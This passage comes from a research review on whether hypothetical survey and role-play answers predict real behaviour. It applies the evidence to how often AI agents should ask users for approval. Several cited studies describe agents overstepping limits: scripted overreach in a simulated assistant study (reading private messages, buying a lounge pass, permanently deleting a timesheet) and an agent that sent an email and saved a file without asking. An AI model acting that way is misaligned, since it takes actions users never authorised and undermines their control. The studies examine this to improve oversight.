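The average errors make every design look slightly better than it was. Most of the 21 real effects were close to zero, so even a survey that found no effects would have matched many of them. The large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants was harder to reproduce. The table with two applicants came very close to its actual size, but the single paragraph showed no clear effect of origin, even though it looked the most like the leaflet.

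The survey was much worse at predicting how many of the real applicants would be rejected. The table with two applicants implied about 21%, but the true figure was 37%. The table therefore had a large average bias and mostly small effect biases, as in the invented survey with cautious answers and many of the studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed.

Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired designs worked better because they made people pay more attention. Respondents who saw two applicants at a time spent about 60% longer on their decisions, but were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty. They were also less likely to accept every applicant, which respondents can do without reading the profiles, making every characteristic look less important than it is.

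This kind of inattention would also distort both the average and the effect in delegation surveys. Suppose again that 20% of people really want a prompt before a reversible action and 50% before an irreversible one. If 40% of survey respondents answer "ask me first" to everything and the rest answer as they would in reality, the survey results will be 52% and 70%. The average will be 26 points too high, and the measured effect of irreversibility will be 18 points instead of 30.

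The university sample reproduced the real effects least accurately. Hainmueller and colleagues had students and staff at a large university in Zurich complete the design that required choosing one of two applicants. They penalised German and Austrian applicants, by 10 and 8 points compared with Dutch ones, but not Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Fourteen of the 21 effects differed significantly from the real ones, compared with six when the main sample used the same design. This is a serious concern for delegation research, which often relies on whoever is easiest to recruit. *DelegationBench* and the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues both used only computer-science students.

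### Surveys that did not match

A similar test with employers in Germany had a very different result. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to companies advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same companies to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, without mentioning the earlier applications. Employers knew that the applicants in the survey were invented. The 480 employers who finished it each judged eight profiles, each with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate.

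The average answers were fairly close. Employers invited 54% of the applicants who wrote to them and said they would invite 59% of those in the survey. The gap would probably be somewhat larger if the applicants were comparable, since the survey included some less qualified applicants whom the real experiment left out.

The effects didn't match. A Turkish name reduced real invitations by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey. Applicants who had dropped out of university did a statistically insignificant 2.8 points better in reality than those who had never gone, but 5 points worse in the survey. Both gaps between the real and survey effects were statistically significant. This is close to the invented survey with flat answers, where checking the averages would have found little wrong.

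Forster and Neugebauer expected the survey to do better on education, because employers have no obvious reason to hide their views about it, but it didn't. Answers were also no closer to real behaviour among respondents who seemed less concerned with making a good impression, those who took longer over the profiles or those who cared more about answering surveys properly. The results didn't improve when the researchers included only respondents who made hiring decisions alone, or when they compared exactly the same employers in both settings.

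Other results are just as mixed. Forster and Neugebauer list six earlier comparisons, including the Swiss one, in which surveys predicted relative effects reasonably well, and four in which they predicted them badly. One of the failures also concerned ethnic discrimination in hiring, which researchers again found in real applications but not in a survey. In most of these comparisons, however, researchers surveyed different people from those whose behaviour they had observed, so some of the mismatches may not be due to the hypothetical stakes.

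Surveys can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) combined experiments on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In surveys, corruption lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers gave real voters information about real politicians, it had no effect. Part of the gap may exist because some voters in the field experiments never received or took in the information. But survey respondents can also reject a corrupt candidate without giving up a party or policy they care about.

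*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2024) offers an explanation for exaggerated effects. In their model, people judge an option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights sum to one. A survey usually mentions fewer features than people would consider in real life, so each one gets more weight. If someone weighs all features equally, each has a weight of one half in a survey with two features and one fifth in a real decision with five, so changing a feature matters only 40% as much in the real decision. An unusually striking feature can also change the weights of the others, which in some cases reverses an effect. In line with the model, Fu and Li found that effects tended to shrink or reverse as they added features to a survey.

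But people can also ignore information in a survey. *External validity of inferred attribute non‐attendance* (2026) compared real and hypothetical payoffs in a laboratory experiment involving emissions permits. It found evidence that participants ignored two of the four features of each choice when payoffs were hypothetical, but no such evidence when payoffs were real. If people ignore a feature in a survey, it will seem not to matter, even if it would matter a great deal once money was involved.

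A survey can therefore overstate a factor's effect by drawing attention to the factor, or understate it because respondents don't bother to think about it. Researchers have not settled when each happens. Möller and Petzold's *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* describes the validation results as highly heterogeneous and proposes a framework based on social norms and costs to explain them. For now, there is no general correction for either effects or averages.

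### How closely agent scenarios resemble the Swiss vote

The Swiss comparison was hard in some ways, because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey and naturalisation was a divisive subject on which people might have hidden their views. In other ways it was unusually favourable. The respondents came from the right municipalities and had made this kind of decision before. Real voters had also decided from a short written description, so the researchers could give respondents almost exactly the same information. Fu and Li think this is a main reason the survey worked.

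Familiarity and matching information can't be enough, because the German recruiters had both. One possible reason for the different results is that interviewing an applicant takes an employer's time, whereas a Swiss voter could accept or reject an applicant with the same effort and no direct burden either way. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that vignette studies may work better for decisions that demand little of the person making them, such as whether to forward an email, but they describe this as speculation.

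Approval prompts are probably the closest equivalent to the Swiss leaflets, since the principal also says yes or no to a short written description. A survey could show the exact wording of real prompts to people who answer them at work, such as the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. It would then share the two main advantages of the Swiss study, though respondents would not have an unfinished task waiting for their answer.

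Most delegation scenarios are much further from the real decision. The one-line travel scenario that Wheeler and colleagues used gave no price, deadline or record of the agent's earlier actions. A principal with a real booking would know all of these, and each could make them care less about whether the ticket was refundable. They might also fail to notice that it was nonrefundable. Someone judging the *DelegationBench* cases can hardly miss whether the agent will move a file to the Trash or delete it permanently, but in real use the difference may be one word in the eleventh prompt of a busy day. For both reasons, scenarios could exaggerate how much irreversibility matters.

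Survey respondents don't have to answer the prompts they ask for, which could have the opposite effect. With real prompts, people will probably get tired of approving actions they could easily undo and stop wanting to be asked about them. They have a better reason to keep the prompts for permanent deletions. The survey would then overstate demand for prompts mainly when actions are reversible, making b2 positive and b3 negative, and it would understate how much irreversibility matters.

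It is hard to say which of these errors would be larger, but how much that matters depends on what the developer needs to know. Fu and Li distinguish between getting an effect's size right, getting its direction right and getting the order of importance right. A developer deciding whether an agent should ask more often before irreversible actions needs only the direction. Both errors would change the effect's size but not necessarily its direction, so a well-made survey of the right people is reasonable evidence for that decision, though the vaccination study shows that even the direction can be wrong. If the screen has room for only one warning, the developer needs to know which feature matters most, and the best Swiss design identified that correctly. To choose between a $50 and a $200 limit on what an agent may spend without asking, the developer needs the actual size of the effect, and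 a survey with hypothetical stakes is weak evidence for that.

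## Do one person's hypothetical answers predict that person's behaviour?

Because the Swiss ballots were secret, nobody could check whether the respondents who rejected Turkish applicants in the survey had also rejected them in the real votes. Researchers who only want an average or an effect can do without that check, but someone building an agent that adapts to each user's questionnaire needs it.

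Suppose 100 people use a booking agent, and 50 of them want it to ask before it rebooks a flight. In a survey, 50 say "ask me first". The survey gives the correct total, but the people who gave that answer could be the same 50 who want to be asked, the other 50, or a mix of both.

| | Perfect link | Weak link (correlation 0.24) | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "ask me", wants to be asked | 50 | 31 | 25 |
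| Said "ask me", doesn't want to be asked | 0 | 19 | 25 |
| Said "go ahead", wants to be asked | 0 | 19 | 25 |
| Said "go ahead", doesn't want to be asked | 50 | 31 | 25 |
| Users an agent would treat correctly | 100 | 62 | 50 |

With the weak link, an agent that followed the questionnaire would be right for 62 of the 100 users, which is better than a coin flip. It would also rebook flights for 19 users without asking them, though they wanted to be asked. If 80 of the 100 users wanted to be asked, an agent that ignored the questionnaire and always asked would be right for all 80. Following the questionnaire would be more accurate than that only if individual answers were quite informative.

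### The mouse experiment

The best-known test of this kind is a moral psychology study, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018). The study tested whether people's answers to trolley problems predict what they do when they face a real one. In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it so that it kills one person instead. Psychologists call diverting it the consequentialist choice because it leads to less harm.

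The researchers had 208 students rate the options in ten written dilemmas on a five-point scale of moral appropriateness. One to two weeks later, the students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 208 students, 192 went through with the decision. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

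In the laboratory, 16% of students did not press the button, but 34% of those who only imagined the situation said they would not press it, an average bias of 18 points.

The ten ratings predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. Bostyn and colleagues measured the link with an odds ratio, which shows how much the odds of pressing the button rise as a student's approval of consequentialist options rises. A ratio of 1 means no link. The ratio was 2.14 for the imagined choice. For the real choice it was 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict the real choice either.

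Both links are weak. In a later reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets equated the ratio of 2.14 with a correlation of about 0.21, and the same conversion gives about 0.08 for the ratio of 1.35. So answers to the ten dilemmas were poor predictors even of another hypothetical answer given in the same sitting. Some of the failure must come from using general moral views to predict one specific act, real or hypothetical.

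No student both imagined and faced the mouse dilemma, so the experiment can't show whether people who say they would press the button actually do so. The experiment is more like predicting whether someone will approve a particular flight from a general questionnaire about control than predicting it from their answer about that flight.

The ratings did predict how students felt. Students who approved more of consequentialist options reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision and, if they pressed the button, pressed it faster. A questionnaire about agents might similarly be poor at predicting who lets an agent send an email but better at predicting who feels uneasy about it.

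### What the critics said

*Psychological Science*, which published the experiment, printed four commentaries and a reply in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging statistical point. Bostyn and colleagues had found that hypothetical answers were significantly linked to hypothetical choices but not to real ones, but they had not tested whether the two links differed from each other. Evans and Brandt ran that test and found no significant difference (p = 0.32), so these data don't establish that hypothetical answers predict hypothetical choices better than they predict real ones. The data don't show that the links were equal either, because the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

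Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how Bostyn and colleagues had used the students' ratings. The students had rated the consequentialist option and its alternative separately, but the main result used only the first rating. Since the students then had to choose between the two options, Plunkett and Greene used the difference between the ratings instead. This difference had an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice, with a p-value of 0.077, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Bostyn and colleagues had reported that the data favoured no link between ratings and real choices by about 5.6 to 1, but with the new score the data favoured neither side.

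Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems were never meant to measure differences between people. Researchers use them to find out why nearly everyone approves of diverting the trolley but disapproves of pushing a man in front of it. They compared criticising trolley problems for failing to predict individual behaviour to criticising a visual illusion for failing to predict how well people see. A developer could likewise learn from a delegation scenario that irreversibility makes people more cautious, but learn almost nothing about which users are cautious.

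Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that the ratings were of what is morally appropriate, while the laboratory recorded what people did, and someone can think an act is right and still not do it. In one of their own experiments with real consequences, people's moral judgments were related to their actions. They also warned against generalising from pain to other harms. When the harm was the loss of a meal at a Ugandan orphanage, 91% of British participants said they would take a meal from one child to save five others from losing theirs, but 80% did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. On average, then, hypothetical answers overstated how often people would act, the opposite of the bias in the mouse experiment.

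Their last objection was that students may not have believed in the shocks. Only 12 of the 198 students who answered a question about this said they had been completely certain that no shocks would come, and leaving them out didn't change the results. But on average, students said they had been 55% certain that no shocks would come. They were asked during the debriefing, so hindsight may have raised that figure. Even so, the stakes probably felt less real to the students than the researchers intended.

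In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment couldn't settle whether the two links differed. They rejected the subtracted score, partly because it treats someone who likes both options the same as someone who dislikes both. They agreed with the fourth commentary that hypothetical dilemmas are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour, because the dilemmas show how people judge others. But they stood by their claim that the dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior", noting that they had a 97% chance of detecting a link in the real-choice group as strong as the hypothetical one.

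This is a good argument against a link of that strength, but the 2018 data are consistent with either a weaker link or none. The sample of 192 students gave an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74, and a lower chance of detecting one as small as the estimated 1.35. The analysis also depended on the answers of about 31 people, the 16% of students who did not press the button.

### Shocks to real people

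In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test with people in place of mice. Across two studies, 794 participants answered traditional written dilemmas. Two weeks later, they had to choose whether to let two people get a painful but safe shock or redirect it to a third. The three people were volunteers working with the researchers, and this time the shocks were real.

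Their answers did predict their choices. The paper describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Psychologists can reasonably call a correlation of 0.24 moderate, but Bostyn's description is the safer guide for someone building a personalised agent. With a correlation that strong, the agent would still be wrong about 38 of the 100 users in the table.

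Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) found a link over a much longer period. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them 15 similar problems in which other participants could lose real $1 bonuses. People who had always chosen the least harm in the old problems were 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real money. But that comparison includes easy cases in which one track was empty. When Dickinson counted only problems with a cost on both sides, the gap was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

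These results change the 2018 paper's conclusion only slightly. The claim in its abstract that hypothetical answers are "not predictive of real-life dilemma behavior" is too strong in general, but the answers still seem to have little predictive value. The newer studies involved different victims and harms, so the link between answers and behaviour may really have been weaker with mice. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which now include a 2025 replication, as mixed.

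The human-shock studies also tested how well a person's real choice predicts their next one. After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, participants faced the same decision again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that participants' first choices did not predict their second ones.

The first choice did not help predict the second, even though two thirds of people chose the same way twice. This can happen when most people prefer the same option. If 79% of people redirect the shock in each round and the two choices are unrelated, about 17% will switch in one direction and 17% in the other, so about two thirds will still choose the same way twice.

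Many who switched had a consistent reason. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." This person may have cared about fairness in both rounds but acted in opposite ways because the situation had changed. Similarly, someone who lets an agent rebook a flight in March but refuses in June may have had the same preference both times, if the March rebooking went badly. An agent that had recorded only the "yes" in March would wrongly expect another in June, but it might have predicted the refusal if it had also recorded the person's reason for agreeing.

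### How noise weakens a link

Noise in either people's answers or their behaviour weakens the correlation between the two. Noise here means variation that doesn't reflect a lasting difference between people. A respondent might misread a question or click the wrong box, and a principal might approve a booking because they are late for a meeting. A weak correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that people are insincere or don't know themselves.

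Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that does reflect lasting differences, from 0 to 1. If the noise on each side is random and unrelated to the other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of behaviour)

The ten dilemmas in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86, based on how well the answers agreed with each other in one sitting. Nobody knows the reliability of a single decision about mice or flights, but suppose it is 0.2, and that the true correlation between people's stated and actual caution is 0.6. Even if everyone answered sincerely, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.86 × 0.2), or about 0.25, which is less than half the true one.

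Watching each person make more decisions brings much of it back, because the accidents average out.

| Decisions observed per person | Reliability of behaviour | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

In this example, a researcher who watched one booking per person would conclude that the survey barely predicted behaviour, but watching 50 bookings by the same people would show that the same answers predicted it fairly well. The mouse experiment recorded only one decision per person, so the weak link between hypothetical answers and behaviour is poor evidence that the students' moral views were insincere.

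A psychologist who wants to know whether people mean what they say should allow for noise. But an agent deciding whether to rebook a particular flight has to predict a single decision, including whatever accidents affect it, so the lower figure of 0.25 is the relevant one. Insincere answers would also weaken the link, so researchers have to measure the noise before attributing a weak link to it.

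### What people say they want from AI, and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, made a similar comparison with AI systems. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's responses and then talked to several AI models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people, 29,347 responses and seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity.

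The chatbots only wrote text, whereas agents take actions, and the scores had no real consequences. But participants were reacting to actual answers to their own messages, which is closer to behaviour than rating a quality in the abstract.

Chen and colleagues found that people who said a quality mattered more to them also rewarded it more, but only under some measures of that quality.

| Measure of the quality | For factuality | Extra points from people who gave the quality higher priority |
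|---|---|---|
| One simple feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08, not clearly different from zero |
| A mix of 12 text features | Features weighted by how well they predicted whether people found a response factual | 0.42 |
| Other people's opinions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's responses | 0.93 |

The first measure was a bad one, and with it alone the researchers would have concluded that people don't reward what they say they value. Responses with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual to participants, and responses with more warnings didn't seem safer. A person who says facts matter probably means they want answers that strike them as factual, and other people's impressions capture this better than a count of capital letters does. The match was also specific, since it disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired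 each priority with other people's opinions about a different quality.

Noise could also explain part of the pattern, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Other people's opinions of a model are averaged over many raters and responses, so they are less noisy than a feature of one response. Even the largest of the three figures is less than one point on a 100-point scale.

Length was the feature most strongly linked to the scores, though the survey never mentioned it. Among answers to the same message, a typical increase in length was associated with a score about 5.6 points higher. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Someone who asked for facts may therefore have been rewarding length without realising it, and a developer who read only the stated priorities would not have known.

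People's specific requests predicted how much weight they later gave to length, while their ranking of the seven qualities added no detectable information. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. In a questionnaire for an agent, "May it spend $50 without asking?" would therefore probably be more informative than "How important is control to you?" Separate evidence is needed on whether people's written instructions match their own later choices.

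### Why six conversations were too few

Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and none had more than seven. To see whether this was enough to learn a person's tastes, Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated from each half how much that person rewarded length, formatting and ten other features. Good estimates would agree across the two halves, but the correlation between them averaged 0.02.

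This result doesn't show whether people have lasting tastes, because the test would have come out near zero either way. The researchers simulated participants with built-in differences in taste, gave them the same number of conversations as the real participants, and repeated the test. The correlations were only 0.006 to 0.044, and doubling the differences raised the highest correlation to 0.13.

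A statistical model that pooled everyone's conversations found lasting differences between people for several features, the largest for length. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and people typically differed from it by 0.17. Some people therefore cared about length several times as much as others did, but the data weren't enough to identify them reliably. The evidence for these differences also depends on the model's assumptions, because a method with fewer assumptions gave a range for length that included zero.

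People were much more consistent in the reasons they gave for their choices. These reasons correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 across the same random halves. But consistent answers don't show what a person will do, which is also true of Wu and colleagues' permission model.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses a person would score higher. A model that made the same predictions for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. They tried four ways of adding the person's stated priorities, and none clearly improved accuracy. Adding the person's specific comments from other conversations raised it by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points without using any personal information.

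Longer histories might help more, and an agent that someone uses every day would collect six decisions in a morning. Until it has many more than that, it should probably rely mostly on what people in general want and let one user's questionnaire change its behaviour only where a mistake would do little harm. If a new user ticks "never ask me" but most users want to be asked before an agent shares their passport scan, the agent should still ask the first few times. Asking delays users who meant their answer by a few seconds, but it protects those who didn't from a disclosure the agent can't undo.

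## Does acting the part of a user change how people treat an agent?

Questionnaires only record what people say. In a role-play study, people type instructions, read prompts and press "allow" or "deny", which looks much closer to real use, but the money, messages and files belong to a fictional person.

In the flight example, Maya could read a description of a booking and say what the agent should do. She could play a traveller called Anna, with Anna's itinerary and a test credit card. Or she could let the agent use her own card and email account, either in a researcher's office or in ordinary life. The table shows what each arrangement lacks.

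| | Imagined case | Assigned role and data | Own account in a study | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she lose money or data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could she embarrass herself in front of people she knows? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she know the background? | Only what the text gives | Only what the role gives | Yes | Yes |
| Does she want the task done for her own reasons? | No | No | Often not | Yes |

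It is hard to guess whether role players will be more or less careful than real users. Role players can't lose money or embarrass themselves, so they have less reason to check what an agent is doing and may be too permissive. Missing background could make them too strict or too lenient. Maya knows when she has to arrive for the wedding, so she might reject a cheap flight that someone playing Anna would accept. But role players are in no hurry, and a real traveller who wants the ticket before the price rises may approve things that a role player would stop to read.

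### Bank customers and a fake attack

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, gave the first experimental evidence from computer security on this question. They recruited 67 customers of one bank from around Harvard University, 61 of them students, and paid each $25 to do five online banking tasks alone in a classroom.

Nineteen participants played a doctor running errands on a Sunday afternoon and used a login the researchers had created. Another 20 played the same doctor but were also told that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The other 28 used their own bank accounts. To protect their privacy, the researchers asked them only for harmless details, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even.

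During the last three tasks, the researchers made the bank's website look more and more like a forgery. They first removed the lock icon and the "https" in the address bar, which indicate a secure connection. Next they removed a picture that customers choose for themselves and that the bank tells them to look for before they type a password. They put a misspelt maintenance notice in its place. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. The connection to the bank was secure throughout.

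| Entered their password after | Role players | Role players told to protect the password | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock and "https" disappeared | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| The chosen picture disappeared | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| The full-page warning appeared | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The totals fall because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

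Schechter and colleagues concluded that playing a role makes people significantly less careful. The fairest comparison is between the ordinary role players and the people using their own accounts, since neither group had read anything about security. The share who ignored the warning was 19 percentage points higher among the role players (approximate 95% interval: −11 to 50), but the difference in overall behaviour was not significant (p = 0.184). It was significant only when the researchers compared the own-account group with the role players who had read about the password (p = 0.038) or with all role players together (p = 0.037).

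Even the pooled result depends on a few people. Three participants using their own accounts reported entering their passwords after the warning, but the researchers' software recorded no password, so the analysis left them out. If they withheld their passwords, the share of own-account participants who entered them falls from 36% to 32%. If they did enter them, it rises to 44%, and the difference from all role players is no longer significant.

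Other problems may have hidden part of the gap. A few role players forgot their role and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role players. Three people refused to take part because they worried about their banking data, and five said they couldn't remember their login details. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, suspected that some of the five were making an excuse, which would mean the study had lost some of its most cautious customers. A colleague of Dhamija's replied that people forget passwords all the time, and that worrying about privacy doesn't make someone good at noticing security signs.

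Patrick objected mainly to the laboratory setting. People who volunteer to "help make online banking better" and then receive banking tasks from university researchers tend to finish those tasks, even if something looks wrong. The pressure to finish also applied to people using their own accounts, so the share who ignored the warning, 36%, may be higher than it would be at home. Schechter and colleagues point out that it could also be lower, because someone with a bill to pay has a better reason to log in than someone checking whether a number is odd. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, were also concerned about the classroom setting and the student sample.

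### When playing a role matters

Role players and people using their own accounts behaved almost identically until the full-page warning appeared. Nobody withheld a password when the lock disappeared, and only two people did when the picture disappeared. A study with only role players would have correctly concluded that these two signs protect hardly anyone. Having something to lose makes little difference to people who haven't noticed a problem. It probably matters more once they have noticed and must decide whether to stop.

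Schechter and colleagues suggest that role play may still be useful for comparing security measures if everyone plays the same role. This would work if role play had only an average bias, but their results suggest that it may also have an effect bias. Between the missing lock and the full-page warning, the share of people withholding their passwords rose by 44 percentage points among ordinary role players and by 64 among people using their own accounts. If this difference isn't due to chance, role play made a strong warning look less effective than it was. The warning always came last, so suspicions raised by the earlier signs may explain some of the increase.

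The same could happen with approval prompts. Role players might approve a calendar search about as often as real users do, because neither group thinks much about the request, but be far more willing than real users to approve a payment. The study would then understate how much more cautious people become when money is involved.

Asking role players to care doesn't seem to solve the problem. Those who had read about protecting the password ignored the warning more often than other role players, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment described by Schechter and colleagues, Whalen and Inkpen asked people to treat made-up credit card details as their own. Many still didn't check whether web pages were secure, because the data wasn't theirs.

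Researchers still have good reasons to use role play. In another experiment that Schechter and colleagues describe, researchers sent students fake emails that seemed to come from their friends, without first asking for consent. The experiment measured real behaviour, and 72% of the students responded, but many later said they felt angry and violated.

### Self-reports and six weeks of real behaviour

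Researchers can also compare what people say they normally do with records of what they did. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) did this for 122 people over six weeks. For most security behaviours, people's answers had no detectable correlation with what they did. The relatively few answers that did correlate mostly concerned a specific action that people had to take regularly.

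People who send emails through an agent every day could probably report whether they read each one before it is sent, but people who have never used an agent have no habit to report.

In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain that people have trouble remembering what they did and predicting what they will do, and that they adjust their answers to suit an audience. Role play avoids the problems with memory and prediction because researchers can watch what people do. It doesn't stop people from adjusting to an audience, since participants still know that someone is studying them.

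### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day as it sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. The assistant requested or took 18 scripted actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

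Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others saw prompts only for the ten actions that an AI model had flagged in advance, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

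| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The rules condition differed less from the model-flagged condition, and that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra participants only for the rules condition, but the results were similar without them.

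The rules made little difference because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant prompted them later, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this condition, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Why people with rules approved more often is less clear. They saw prompts only in categories they had set to "ask", so the most cautious people, who had chosen "never", weren't answering. But that can't explain everything, because the assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action (35%). This was despite ten of the 35 having blocked access to private information altogether.

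Before the simulated day, all participants answered general questions about similar actions. People in the condition with rules later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a type they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one. No real money or data was involved at either point, so hypothetical bias in the usual sense can't explain the change. Moving from an imagined case to a simulated one was apparently enough to change many answers.

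The wording may have been partly responsible. The earlier survey question described an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The later simulation prompt was about reading "your private messages", and participants had to work out that the task didn't require it. People probably object more when the overreach is pointed out to them than when they have to notice it themselves. Real prompts may not point it out either, so the simulation was probably more realistic than the survey in this respect.

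In other respects, it was much less realistic. Nobody paid for the lounge pass or got to use the lounge, and there were no private messages to read. People usually overstate what they would pay for ordinary goods, so the approval rates for purchases are probably too high. Approval rates for reading private messages may also be too high, since participants had no particular conversation to feel embarrassed about.

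Participants also had no timesheets of their own at risk, so they couldn't know whether the old one mattered. A real user might know that it was useless, or that a pay dispute depended on it. Some overreach is also welcome. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. Yan's labels show whether an action was part of the assigned task, but only someone with a trip of their own can say whether they would have welcomed that action.

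Real users, however, may be more impatient. People who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about eight seconds per prompt, during a session with nothing else to do. Someone trying to leave for the airport might spend less. The study is good evidence that people can set cautious-looking rules and then approve most of the actions they are asked about, but it is weak evidence of how often they would let an assistant read their real messages.

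### An email that went to a test account

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students role-play as users of a working agent. The agent ran on the researchers' computer and sent its email to a test account, so no professor received the email and no student's grade depended on it.

The students still objected to what the agent did. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but thought it should have stopped for a review because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, though the schedule was useful. They mainly regretted that the agent hadn't checked with them. They rated the email task as fairly successful, at 3.70 out of 5, although this was the lowest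 of the five tasks.

The researchers had asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, so a student who was only slightly bothered by the missing preview might well have mentioned it. The students' unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than their ratings, which show that they wanted the agent to ask first much more for the email than for any other task.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that real consequences would make the regret stronger, because students objected even though they knew the email was going to a test account. The study didn't test this, but it is plausible, especially since a real student would know things about the professor that weren't in the made-up notes. Real consequences could also reduce regret, since a student with a real question and a deadline that night might be relieved that the email had been sent.

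The role play weakens the evidence more for another conclusion, that irreversible actions visible to others worry people more than high stakes do. In the task with the highest stakes, the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit and checked for missing materials. Students rated their desire for it to ask first at only 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for the email. But the stakes were hypothetical, since nobody could fail a course by choosing the wrong file. The agent also didn't submit anything, so it had less to ask about. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways, and all students did the tasks in the same order. The gap in ratings could be much smaller with real coursework.

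Students seemed to recognise the difference. On average, they rated their agreement that they would be comfortable only in a low-risk setting at 4.00 out of 5, and their hesitation about using the agent with real personal accounts at 3.85. If they acted on this, some wouldn't connect their own email at all, and those who did would probably be less cautious than the average participant.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

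Some researchers replace the role player with a language model. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, gave nine models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including each person's experience with AI and general views on privacy, and asked the models to predict those people's answers about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 48.8%, although this method had the advantage of using everyone's answers.

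The main problem is that all five studies used questionnaires, though Flemings and Annavaram describe the answers as people's actual privacy behaviour. In one, the permission study by Wu and colleagues, people imagined a future assistant. Another asked people how often they shared personal information with chatbots. Even a model that matched every answer would be wrong wherever the answers differ from what people do.

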